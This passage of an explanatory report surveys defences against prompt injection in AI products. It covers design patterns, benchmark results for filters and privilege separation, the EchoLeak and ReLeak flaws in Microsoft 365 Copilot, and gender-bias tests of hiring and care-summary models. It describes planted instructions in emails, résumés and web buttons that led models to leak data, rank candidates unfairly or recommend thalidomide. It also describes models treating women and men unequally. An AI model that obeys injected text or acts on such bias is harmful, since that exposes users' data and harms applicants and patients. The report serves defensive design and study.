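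Later tests support their doubts about filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with five models, first with fixed attacks and then with attacks adapted to each defence. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. PIGuard also removed so much harmless text that agents completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Three designs that restrict the agent's actions did better, with attacks succeeding at most 11% of the time on any type of task. Without such restrictions, attacks worked best when the user let a document decide what to do, for example by asking the agent to carry out everything on a to-do list.

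Another option is to ask the user to confirm each sensitive action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat this as an extra precaution for tasks that are not urgent. Tired or overloaded users approve unsafe actions, and annoyed users stop reading the requests. In one of the ten examples, an assistant runs commands on the user's computer, and most users would not understand the commands they had to approve. In another, an assistant drafts emails, and even a careful user could miss private data hidden in a message.

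### The six patterns

Suppose an assistant can read a user's calendar and send emails, and an attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation that contains planted instructions.

With the action-selector pattern, the model only translates the user's request into one or more actions from a fixed list. It never sees the results of those actions, so it never reads the invitation. This blocks the attack completely, but the assistant can do only what its developers put on the list.

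The plan-then-execute pattern is more flexible. The model decides on all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Instructions hidden in a calendar invitation cannot add a third action or change the recipient, but they can change what the email says. The pattern also does not protect against prompt injections in the user's request.

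Map-reduce suits tasks with many documents. A separate copy of the model, with no access to harmful tools, reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. If the task is to find invoices, instructions hidden in one file can make the model count that file as an invoice, but they cannot affect how the product treats the other files.

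The dual LLM pattern divides the work between a privileged model, which plans and uses tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an email address, for instance, ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can pass that label to the email tool without seeing the address. An attacker therefore cannot give the privileged model new instructions, but may still trick the quarantined model into picking out the wrong address.

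In code then execute, the privileged model writes a program that can call tools and quarantined models. This allows more complicated tasks than a simple plan does. As with plan then execute, the invitation could still alter the text of the email.

Context minimization mainly defends against attacks by the user. Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The software turns the request into a database search, then deletes the request before the model writes its reply, so the model doesn't see the instruction when it writes. The user's text can still influence the search.

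Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, because none of them is likely to cover every threat.

### The résumé screener

The résumé-screening agent ranks job candidates, compares them and answers a recruiter's questions about them. The attacker is a candidate, who controls everything in their own résumé and may want to raise their ranking or lower someone else's. They can include text that software reads but a recruiter cannot see.

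The naive design puts the recruiter's request, the job requirements and all the résumés into one prompt. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested a similar set-up with ten invented candidates for an IT support job. When all ten were equally qualified, adding a one-sentence instruction to one résumé raised that candidate by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 places with GPT-4o-mini. In a mixed group, the instruction raised candidates with five years' experience by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek, enough to overtake most of those with ten years. The advantage nearly disappeared when about 80% of the candidates added the instruction. The size of these effects may differ for other jobs and models.

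Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three safer designs. In the first, the model turns the job requirements into search queries, and ordinary software returns the most similar résumés. In the second, which uses map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each résumé and returns only a score or a few fixed details, such as years of experience. Software then ranks the candidates.

The third uses the dual LLM pattern to write summaries. The privileged model writes a sentence with blanks, such as "___ has ___ more years of experience than the other candidates." Quarantined models extract the facts from each résumé, and a program works out what goes in the blanks.

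| Design | What a malicious résumé can still do | What the recruiter gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one prompt | Raise its own ranking and lower others' | Accuracy with more than a few dozen résumés |
| Search | Raise its own ranking | Summaries, and criteria that a similarity search cannot handle |
| Map-reduce | Raise its own ranking | Summaries |
| Dual LLM | Put false facts about its candidate into a summary | Freely written summaries, and time spent getting a good template |

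The researchers suggest map-reduce for ranking and the dual LLM pattern for summaries. They are not very worried that an injected prompt can still raise a résumé's ranking, since a candidate could do the same with a good-looking résumé. This seems too relaxed, because a shortlist has a fixed number of places and a candidate who gets onto it through deception takes an honest candidate's place. None of the designs addresses discrimination, which can happen even when every résumé is honest.

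### What applicants hide

The remaining gap matters more because of how applicants use hidden text. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment company where one of them works. About 1% contained hidden text intended to influence screening. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text listed skills, experience or other qualifications and contained no instructions.

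Qualifications hidden in a résumé barely fit the usual definition of prompt injection, and applicants were already using them in 2019, before screening with language models was common. Map-reduce does not stop them, because the model that reads the résumé would report the hidden skills as facts, in the format the software expects.

A more suitable control is to compare the text extracted by software with the page a person sees. The study's faster detector finds text hidden from readers, then uses a model to classify whether it is an attempt to manipulate the screening. This costs about $0.0001 per résumé. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 86.1% of its alarms are correct, so roughly 280 of the 2,030 résumés it flagged probably belonged to applicants who had done nothing wrong. An employer should therefore have a person review each flagged résumé before rejecting the applicant. The study did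 not test whether hidden text changed any hiring decision.

General-purpose detectors did much worse on these résumés. Two found at most 7% of the manipulated résumés. A third, DataSentinel, had been nearly perfect against known attacks in earlier tests, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Here it flagged almost every résumé, and fewer than one in 100 of its alarms were correct.

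Instructions and training have modestly reduced successful attacks, but they have also caused more honest applicants to be rejected. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told the screening model to reject anyone who tried to cheat, which lowered the success rate of attacks by 10.1 percentage points but raised wrongful rejections by 12.5 points. Training a model to notice inserted instructions worked slightly better, lowering the success rate by 15.4 points and raising wrongful rejections by 10.4 points. Together, the two defences lowered the success rate by 26.3 points, but some types of attack had succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence.

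*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports a much better result from a simpler measure, which is to put markers around the candidate's text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. This stopped every attack, while 16.7% of attacks still worked against filters alone. However, the test used a simulated screener that looked for instructions only outside the markers, so success was guaranteed. A real language model also reads the text between the markers and may follow instructions it finds there.

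### The medication-leaflet chatbot

This chatbot answers questions about medicines using their official leaflets, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust because the pharmaceutical industry is heavily regulated. The attacker is the user, who might try to make the chatbot say something the company may not legally say, perhaps to embarrass the company with a screenshot. Depending on the country, that could include discussing a competitor, giving medical advice or wrongly denying a side effect. The rules can be very strict. If someone on an antidepressant asks whether they can take paracetamol for a headache, even telling them to ask a doctor could be a problem, because that advice does not come from the leaflet.

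In the first design, the model answers the question and cites the part of the leaflet it used. The user can check the citation, but an injected instruction can still make the model give an illegal answer, and the model may make mistakes even without an attack.

The researchers prefer context minimization, in which the model uses the question only to find relevant passages and the software shows those passages to the user. In a more user-friendly version, a model summarises the passages without seeing the question. Users lose flexibility, because they get extracts or a general summary instead of an answer to what they asked. An attacker can still influence which passages the model selects, and might get it to leave out a warning. Summaries can also introduce errors that are not in the leaflet.

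The design could also fail badly without an attacker. If a user writes that they have deliberately taken too many tablets, the chatbot might show the leaflet's passage on overdose, but the model could not respond to the user's state of mind because it never receives the question. The builder would need a separate check for danger that runs before the software deletes the question, and would have to agree with the company's lawyers on whether the chatbot may show a crisis number that is not in the leaflet.

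### The medical-diagnosis chatbot

This chatbot is an intermediary between patients and a doctor. It summarises a patient's symptoms and searches a medical database, and if it finds no suitable answer, it asks the doctor. It then explains the diagnosis to the patient in plain language. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust the database and the doctor, so the attacker is again the user, who wants the chatbot to give false information or behave badly. This could harm the provider's reputation or cause legal trouble.

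The first design uses context minimization, deleting the patient's message before the model explains the diagnosis. But the model still has its own summary of the symptoms, which might contain instructions from the patient's message. A doctor who reads the summary would probably notice anything strange, unless the text is hidden. A stricter version deletes the summary too, so nothing the patient wrote can influence how the explanation is worded, but the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said.

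Their last design allows the symptom summary to contain only fixed fields, which leaves no room for instructions. They expect it to keep most of the usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format. A temperature or the number of days a cough has lasted fits easily, but a patient's description of an unfamiliar kind of pain may not. If the form has no field for suicidal thoughts, the software would drop them, and the doctor would never know the patient had mentioned them.

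Both medical examples treat the user as the attacker, but a patient can also be the victim. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack in which someone alters a patient's messages before they reach the model. Three small commercial models gave the unsafe recommendation the attacker wanted in 102 of 108 altered conversations and in 4 of 108 unaltered ones. The researchers then tested whether larger models would recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five.

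These models had no trusted database or doctor behind them, so the designs above might have prevented many of the unsafe recommendations. The designs would not prevent a wrong diagnosis based on altered symptoms. And if the attacker's code runs in the patient's browser, it could change the chatbot's reply on the screen, however well the provider has protected the model.

### Security and usefulness in tests

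Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not build or test their ten products. The closest test of their fixed fields is in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* by Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), who built three agents in which the quarantined model could send the privileged model only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list.

| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
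|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Two of the agents lost no usefulness. The bug-fixing agent solved about a third fewer problems, because people describe bugs in ordinary language and the fixed fields leave out most of what they write. A diagnosis chatbot could have the same difficulty with descriptions of symptoms.

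Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop false information. The shopping agent reduces the problem by turning each customer review into two scores and using the median, so one dishonest review has little effect. A résumé screener cannot do this, because it has only one résumé for each candidate.

Researchers have also tested CaMeL, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give as an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a competing system, also called SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let a small share of attacks through.

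Much of this loss comes from rules about where untrusted data may go. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without these rules. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded with one of the models, because attackers could alter the data the program handled. With the rules, every attack failed, but usefulness fell sharply. Even without the rules, attackers should not have been able to choose the agent's actions, but in two trials they did. In both, the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the agent wrote a program that would carry out whatever the file contained.

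*SPA* (2026) shows how stopping the last few attacks can reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. An agent that made its plan first completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks, and four attacks on it succeeded. Adding rules about untrusted data stopped all 949 attacks but cut completed tasks by almost half, to 29.0%. That could still be worthwhile, since all four successful attacks were in banking tasks.

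*INFUSE* (2026) adapted two defenses that limit the system, CaMeL and Progent, and tested each with five models. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, but a model trained to resist injection did. Progent, which restricts an agent's permissions, also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usefulness data. These results apply only to the adapted versions, so they do not refute the other tests, but they show that a builder cannot assume a pattern will work after adapting it to a new product.

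*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's security should depend mainly on limits on the system, but that some decisions still need a model or a person. It also warns that existing benchmarks can make agents look more useful and more secure than they are.

The patterns suit products with a narrow purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and they recommend building agents for specific applications. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows how much harder planning gets when an agent has to operate a computer. Plans for AgentDojo tasks contained 4.9 tool calls on average, while plans for using a computer contained 19.8, or 41.1 in a version that made the agent check the screen as it worked. The agents' usefulness depended mainly on the quality of the model that wrote the plan. The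 developers of a leaflet chatbot can anticipate most of what it will need to do, but this is much harder for a general office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

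## Microsoft 365 Copilot: an anticipated attack that still got through

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside office programs such as Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. A worker can ask it to summarise the morning's email or find last year's budget, and it searches the messages and files that the worker has permission to open. But anyone who knows the worker's email address can put text in the mailbox that Copilot searches. A what-if group would soon ask what happens if an incoming message contains instructions for Copilot.

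People had already raised this question when researchers found EchoLeak, a serious flaw of this kind, in 2025. Microsoft's account of its defences cites a 2023 academic paper on indirect prompt injection against real products. *Architecting secure Gen AI applications*, a guide for developers that was online before EchoLeak became public, describes an attacker who hides a prompt in an email and so acts with the recipient's identity. *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, an article by Ho on Microsoft's news site, gives a similar example in which an email assistant follows a hidden prompt and reveals confidential data.

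### Lowering the odds and ruling out an outcome

Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

| Measure | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model how to treat text from outside | Lowers the odds |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request | Lowers the odds |
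| Prompt Shields | A trained classifier looks for planted instructions | Lowers the odds |
| Permissions and sensitivity labels | Keep chosen files out of Copilot's reach | Rules out a leak of those files |
| Blocked exits | Software refuses known ways of sending data out, such as certain untrusted links | Rules out a leak by those routes |
| Consent | The worker has to approve an action | Rules out the action without approval, but the worker may approve a bad one |

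Spotlighting has three forms. The software can put random markers before and after the untrusted text, insert a special character throughout it, or convert all of it into a code that the model can read. In each case, the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in that text. The model may still follow them, so spotlighting only makes a successful attack less likely.

Microsoft trained Prompt Shields on known attacks in several languages and keeps updating it. When it flags text, the product has to block that text or respond in some other way, and the alert can also go to the customer's security team. Microsoft describes reliable detection with no misses as an unsolved research problem.

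The company therefore tries to limit what a successful injection can do. Copilot normally has the same access as the worker, but a customer can label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. After the outside researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to get data out through images, Microsoft blocked it and looked for variants. Some actions also need the worker's consent. For instance, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the worker has to send it.

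Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* similarly advises builders to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to assess the risk while they are still designing the interface, prompts and architecture. The extra layers of defense can slow the product down and need several teams to maintain them, and detectors sometimes block legitimate work.

A deterministic guarantee also covers only the route it blocks. If the debt charity's software removed every outside link from the assistant's replies, a fraudulent lender's letter could not leak data through a link, even if the model followed the letter's instructions. Data could still leak through the assistant's email tool.

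### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. It published its findings that June, after Microsoft fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The public record of security flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

An attacker could have sent a worker an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the worker later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data outside the company. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the worker did not need to open the email or click on anything.

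SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists the defenses already in place: a classifier for planted instructions, filters on links and images, and a policy meant to stop data from leaving. The attack got past all of them. The classifier's failure is unsurprising, since it could only make a successful attack less likely. The other failures are more instructive because those defenses applied fixed rules about where data could go, and such rules can leave a gap even when they work as written.

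Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It told reporters it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. In a later guide for designers, it went further and said that no customers were affected. Outsiders cannot check either statement, but the claim to have found no evidence is easier to support, because the worker would have seen nothing unusual during an attack.

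Tim Erlin, of the security firm Wallarm, told SiliconANGLE that the specific technique might not have been predictable but that a discovery of this kind "was bound to happen". Microsoft had identified the hazard and built controls against it. The last step of STPA is to ask how each control could fail, and the public accounts do not show how thoroughly Microsoft had done this before Aim Security did it from outside.

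Based on the case, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend in *EchoLeak* giving an assistant only the access its work requires, separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, and making access depend on where text came from. Under the last rule, a request that began in a stranger's email would not give access to the same files as one the worker typed. They also call for continuous testing by people who try to break the product.

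### Four more flaws in 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft published a record of another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824. Researchers at Varonis Threat Labs had combined three bugs into an attack they named SearchLeak. It could have exposed emails, calendar details and files, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Unlike EchoLeak, it needed the worker to click a link.

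Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records the flaw as critical, fully mitigated and not exploited. Experts disagreed about its severity even though it was a known flaw in a single product. Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, made three more zero-click flaws public on 3 December 2026. Cato had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team made both discoveries. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato told Microsoft about the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed one on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November. The last two fixes therefore took about 12 to 16 weeks. Cato knows of no affected customers.

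The team concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI products, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but the fixes confirm that the flaws were real. Faisal also points out that Copilot had gained new abilities since EchoLeak, which had opened new ways for data to leave. Any new feature can therefore make a list of blocked routes incomplete.

### How much do detection filters help?

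Cato found that Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. Researchers publish the attacks that work, usually after refining them, so these three successes do not show how many cruder attempts the filters catch. Microsoft's descriptions of its defences do not give a catch rate for Prompt Shields either.

In the 2026 AutoDojo and résumé tests, filters that had stopped all or nearly all known attacks did much worse against adapted attacks and hidden text from real applicants. Copilot's filters, model and incoming text differ from those in the tests, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

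Even a very good filter would not solve the problem, because an attacker can easily try again. Suppose a filter catches 99% of malicious emails, and an attacker sends one to each of 500 employees. If each email has an independent 1% chance of getting through, about five will, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. An attacker who studies which attempts fail can get even more through.

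To make its testing more like a real attack, Microsoft ran a public contest, LLMail-Inject, in which more than 800 people tried to defeat defences against prompt injection. It released the 370,000 prompts they wrote. Its researchers have also built TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activity, instead of the text, for signs of an injection.

### Willison's three-part warning

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) offers a quick way to find out where such a failure would matter. He warns against combining three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the system to send them the private data through the outside connection.

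The danger arises because a language model receives the user's question, the company's files and the stranger's email as a single piece of text, and cannot reliably distinguish who wrote which part. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) applied the warning to Copilot and noted that a dozen other products had already had similar problems.

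Before writing any code, a team can use the warning as a design check by asking whether a feature has all three properties and, if so, which one could be removed. Removing any of them from Copilot would make it less useful.

| Property | Where Copilot has it | What removing it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The worker's email and files | Answers about the worker's own work |
| Untrusted content | Messages and documents from outside | Summaries of a normal inbox |
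| A way out | Anything that makes a connection outside the company | Some links, outside content and automatic features |

The product loses least by giving up the third row, which helps to explain why Microsoft puts so much effort into blocking ways for data to leave. But the third row is hard to give up completely, because the worker sees a link or an image as part of a reply and may not think of it as a connection to someone else's computer.

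A product can have all three properties without combining them in one session. The debt charity's assistant could read an uploaded letter in a session that cannot access client files or send anything. Several of the six design patterns for agents separate untrusted text from powerful tools in a similar way.

A related rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", covers cases where a team cannot remove any of the properties. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* quotes it, an agent that needs all three in one session should not work autonomously and needs, at a minimum, a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing something as well as communicating. An agent that deletes a client's records on a stranger's instructions would fail the Rule of Two even if no data left the charity.

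Neither check catches every injection. A résumé with planted instructions can get its author a better ranking without stealing anything. Microsoft also found more than 50 prompts that 31 companies had planted behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make an assistant remember them favourably and recommend them later. This works without leaking private data, and the user may never learn why the assistant prefers one product. The companies were ordinary businesses in 14 industries, whereas the known attacks on Copilot came from security researchers.

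### Asking designers to think like attackers

In January 2026, Microsoft published *Think Like an Ethical Design Hacker*, a guide for people who design how AI products look and behave. It asks them to look for possible misuse before a product is built. It describes six habits of mind, such as anticipating misuse, understanding what drives the model's output and removing personal details from data by default.

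Much of the guidance consists of questions that would suit a SWIFT leader's checklist. What does the product do automatically that someone could manipulate? How might an attacker turn an ordinary request, such as summarising emails, into a harmful one? Could someone piece together small clues by using a feature repeatedly?

The examples show that some of these failures can happen without an attacker. In one, a manager asks a financial assistant for the team's spending and travel costs, and it also reveals salaries and bonuses because it interprets "spending" too broadly. The suggested controls are a clarifying question, role-based access, and checks for answers that draw on more data than the user asked for. Only role-based access would reliably keep the salaries from a manager who has no right to see them.

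Microsoft also uses EchoLeak to argue that designers share responsibility for security. Copilot read text the worker could not see and acted on it without any signal, so the worker could not intervene. The guidance suggests letting the assistant read only the text that users can see, showing when it is processing untrusted content, and requiring approval before it fetches anything from an outside link.

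The first remedy would make instructions harder to hide, but according to Microsoft's 2025 account, even a plain text file can carry an injection. A worker who never opens an email also won't see the instructions in it. The second depends on a busy person noticing a cue and knowing how to respond. Approval is the strongest of the three because it would interrupt the leak even after the model had followed the injected instructions. It would work best if Copilot requested approval rarely and showed exactly where the data was going.

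## Gender discrimination in hiring tools and care records

A hiring tool can treat women worse than men without anyone attacking it. A team can investigate the question "what if it treats women worse?" with a paired test, for example by giving the tool two versions of a résumé that differ only in gender. The team first has to decide what counts as worse, which could be fewer interviews, a lower salary or a care record summary that leaves out an illness. The choice matters because a model can favour women on one measure and men on another.

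### From a question to a ratio

Suppose an employer tests a screening tool on 100 pairs of résumés, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.70. This is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a guideline used in US employment practice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) explain in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* that a ratio below 0.80 counts as initial evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that its selection method is relevant to the job.

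The ratio alone does not show whether the gap is due to chance. If the 200 résumés came from unrelated people and the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 7% of the time. With 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Pairs give the team more to go on, because it can look at the cases in which changing the gender changed the decision. These two invented sets of results have the same ratio:

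| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions selected | 26 | 10 |
| Only the man selected | 14 | 30 |
| Only the woman selected | 2 | 18 |
| Neither selected | 58 | 42 |
| Ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probability of so uneven a split by chance | 0.4% | 11% |

In set A, nearly every changed decision went against the woman. In set B, the tool's decisions changed often and in both directions, which looks more like inconsistency than clear bias.

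With real applicants, a low ratio could also reflect differences in experience. A paired test rules out that explanation because both versions have the same qualifications. A ratio above 0.80 does not prove that a tool is fair. If a tool selected 90 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women, the ratio would be 0.89, but ten fewer women than men would get through. A ratio above or below 0.80 does not settle whether the employer broke the law.

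The team also needs varied test cases. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends writing a few dozen realistic queries per category by hand, then generating more. The queries can refer to gender and other traits directly or indirectly, and should vary in tone, length and wording. In a résumé, "she/her" refers to gender directly, while a first name or membership of a women's football team does so indirectly. In paired tests, the variety should be between pairs. Within a pair, only the reference to gender should change, so that the team can tell whether gender caused any difference in the output.

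### Résumé tests that point both ways

Amazon abandoned an experimental résumé screener in 2018 after its own audits found gender bias, as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi recount in *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025). In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan published an early test of language models for résumé screening. They used three embedding models to rank résumés by how well each matched a job description. The test covered nine occupations, from chief executive to secondary school teacher, according to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026).

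Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) that the models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Men's names were favoured in less than the remaining 88.9%, because some comparisons showed no clear preference. The models also favoured names associated with White people in 85% of comparisons.

Later researchers asked chat models to make the decision. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi gave six mid-sized open models 332,044 job ads from an Indian government website. For each ad, the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates with no résumés, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used real résumés from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns.

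*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) matched invented applicants with about 6,000 real entry-level US jobs, giving 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 women's and 12 men's names.

Two studies also covered pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 résumés to seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Keita and colleagues used 2,484 résumés and five models.

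| Study | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Which of two people to interview | Most models favoured men; the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% |
| Karvonen and Marks | Whether to interview | Models favoured women when the prompt included realistic details |
| Gao and colleagues | Whether to arrange a phone interview | GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points; ten of 12 later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points |
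| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Score from 1 to 10 | Women scored 0.16 points higher on average |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Whether to hire | Women were 14.46% more likely to be hired |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | How much to pay | Five of the seven models offered women less on average |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | All five models gave men more, by 0.98% to 2.82% |

### Why the results differ

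The direction of a model's gender bias can depend on the decision being tested. In a study by Gerszberg and colleagues, models that were more willing to hire women often offered them less than men for the same résumé. The researchers asked about hiring and pay separately, so the lower offers did not result from hiring more women. Across all industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. A team that tested only interview decisions would miss this gap.

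The age of the model seems to matter too. GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only model in the study by Gao and colleagues that significantly favoured men. Two later models, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then came closer to neutral. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test how training caused the change. In JobFair, a 2024 test cited by Hoffstedde and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was instead biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction.

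The models in the Indian study saw only a job ad and each candidate's title, so stereotypes could easily influence their choices. They chose men more often for construction work and women more often for personal care. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then adjusted each model so that it chose women half the time. Most models still tended to choose women for lower-paid jobs, so an overall ratio of 1.0 can hide unequal treatment. In about 2% of the ads, the employer openly asked for a man or a woman, and the models mostly complied. A team could add such requests to its what-if list.

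Small changes in wording also affect salary estimates. Keita and colleagues gave the male résumés words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. They then used 300 of the résumés to separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the total gap.

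A job ad can affect a model's hiring recommendations as much as a résumé does. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for a Japanese recruitment company, tested six small open models on 40 invented ads. Ads with words such as "competitive" lowered the models' recommendations for women, while ads with words such as "collaborative" partly reversed the penalty. The job titles changed along with the wording, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of individual words.

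Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with short, simple prompts that included an instruction to be fair. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps in their main results were by race, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The models still favoured women after the researchers removed the diversity language from one company's description.

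An employer therefore has to test its own product, because it cannot look up whether "AI" in general favours men or women. The tests should cover every decision the product makes, using the same model, prompt and job ads the employer will use. They should also cover gaps in both directions, since a tool that favours women also treats applicants unequally.

The employer should also include some obviously weak résumés, because a screener that gives every candidate the same score would pass any paired test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a model can look unbiased because it can't judge candidates at all.

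### The same care record for a man and a woman

Some local authorities in England use language models to shorten social workers' long notes. The concern is that these summaries may make one person's needs look smaller than another's. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested what happens to the summaries when only the person's gender changes.

Rickman started with real descriptions of older people's needs, written between 2010 and 2020 at a London local authority. He removed records that involved domestic violence and records that would not make sense after a gender swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 then produced a version of each remaining record with the gender changed. One record described Mrs Smith, "an 87 year old, white British woman", and its counterpart described Mr Smith, with the same flat and the same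 difficulty walking. Rickman kept only the 617 pairs whose sentences matched in length, apart from gendered words.

Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models were recent at the time, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two were older, BART and T5. Rickman compared the summaries' tone, the subjects they covered and the words they used.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in the subjects or words it used, or in its tone. BART and T5 showed some differences, and Gemma showed the most:

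| Count in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The totals for health terms differ by 5% to 8%, but some individual summaries differ much more. In one pair, the man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". In another, the summaries described an 84-year-old man with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and a woman who was independent "despite her limitations".

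These differences came mostly from Gemma's summaries leaving out facts about women, rather than from the model inventing illnesses for men. Rickman checked 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones across all four models, 11 of them in summaries about women.

This could affect care because local authorities allocate services according to need. A manager who reads that a man cannot look after himself, and that a woman in the same condition manages well, may send help to the man sooner. Rickman says an in-person assessment should correct some false impressions, but he thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct them all. He did not measure whether the summaries changed anyone's decision.

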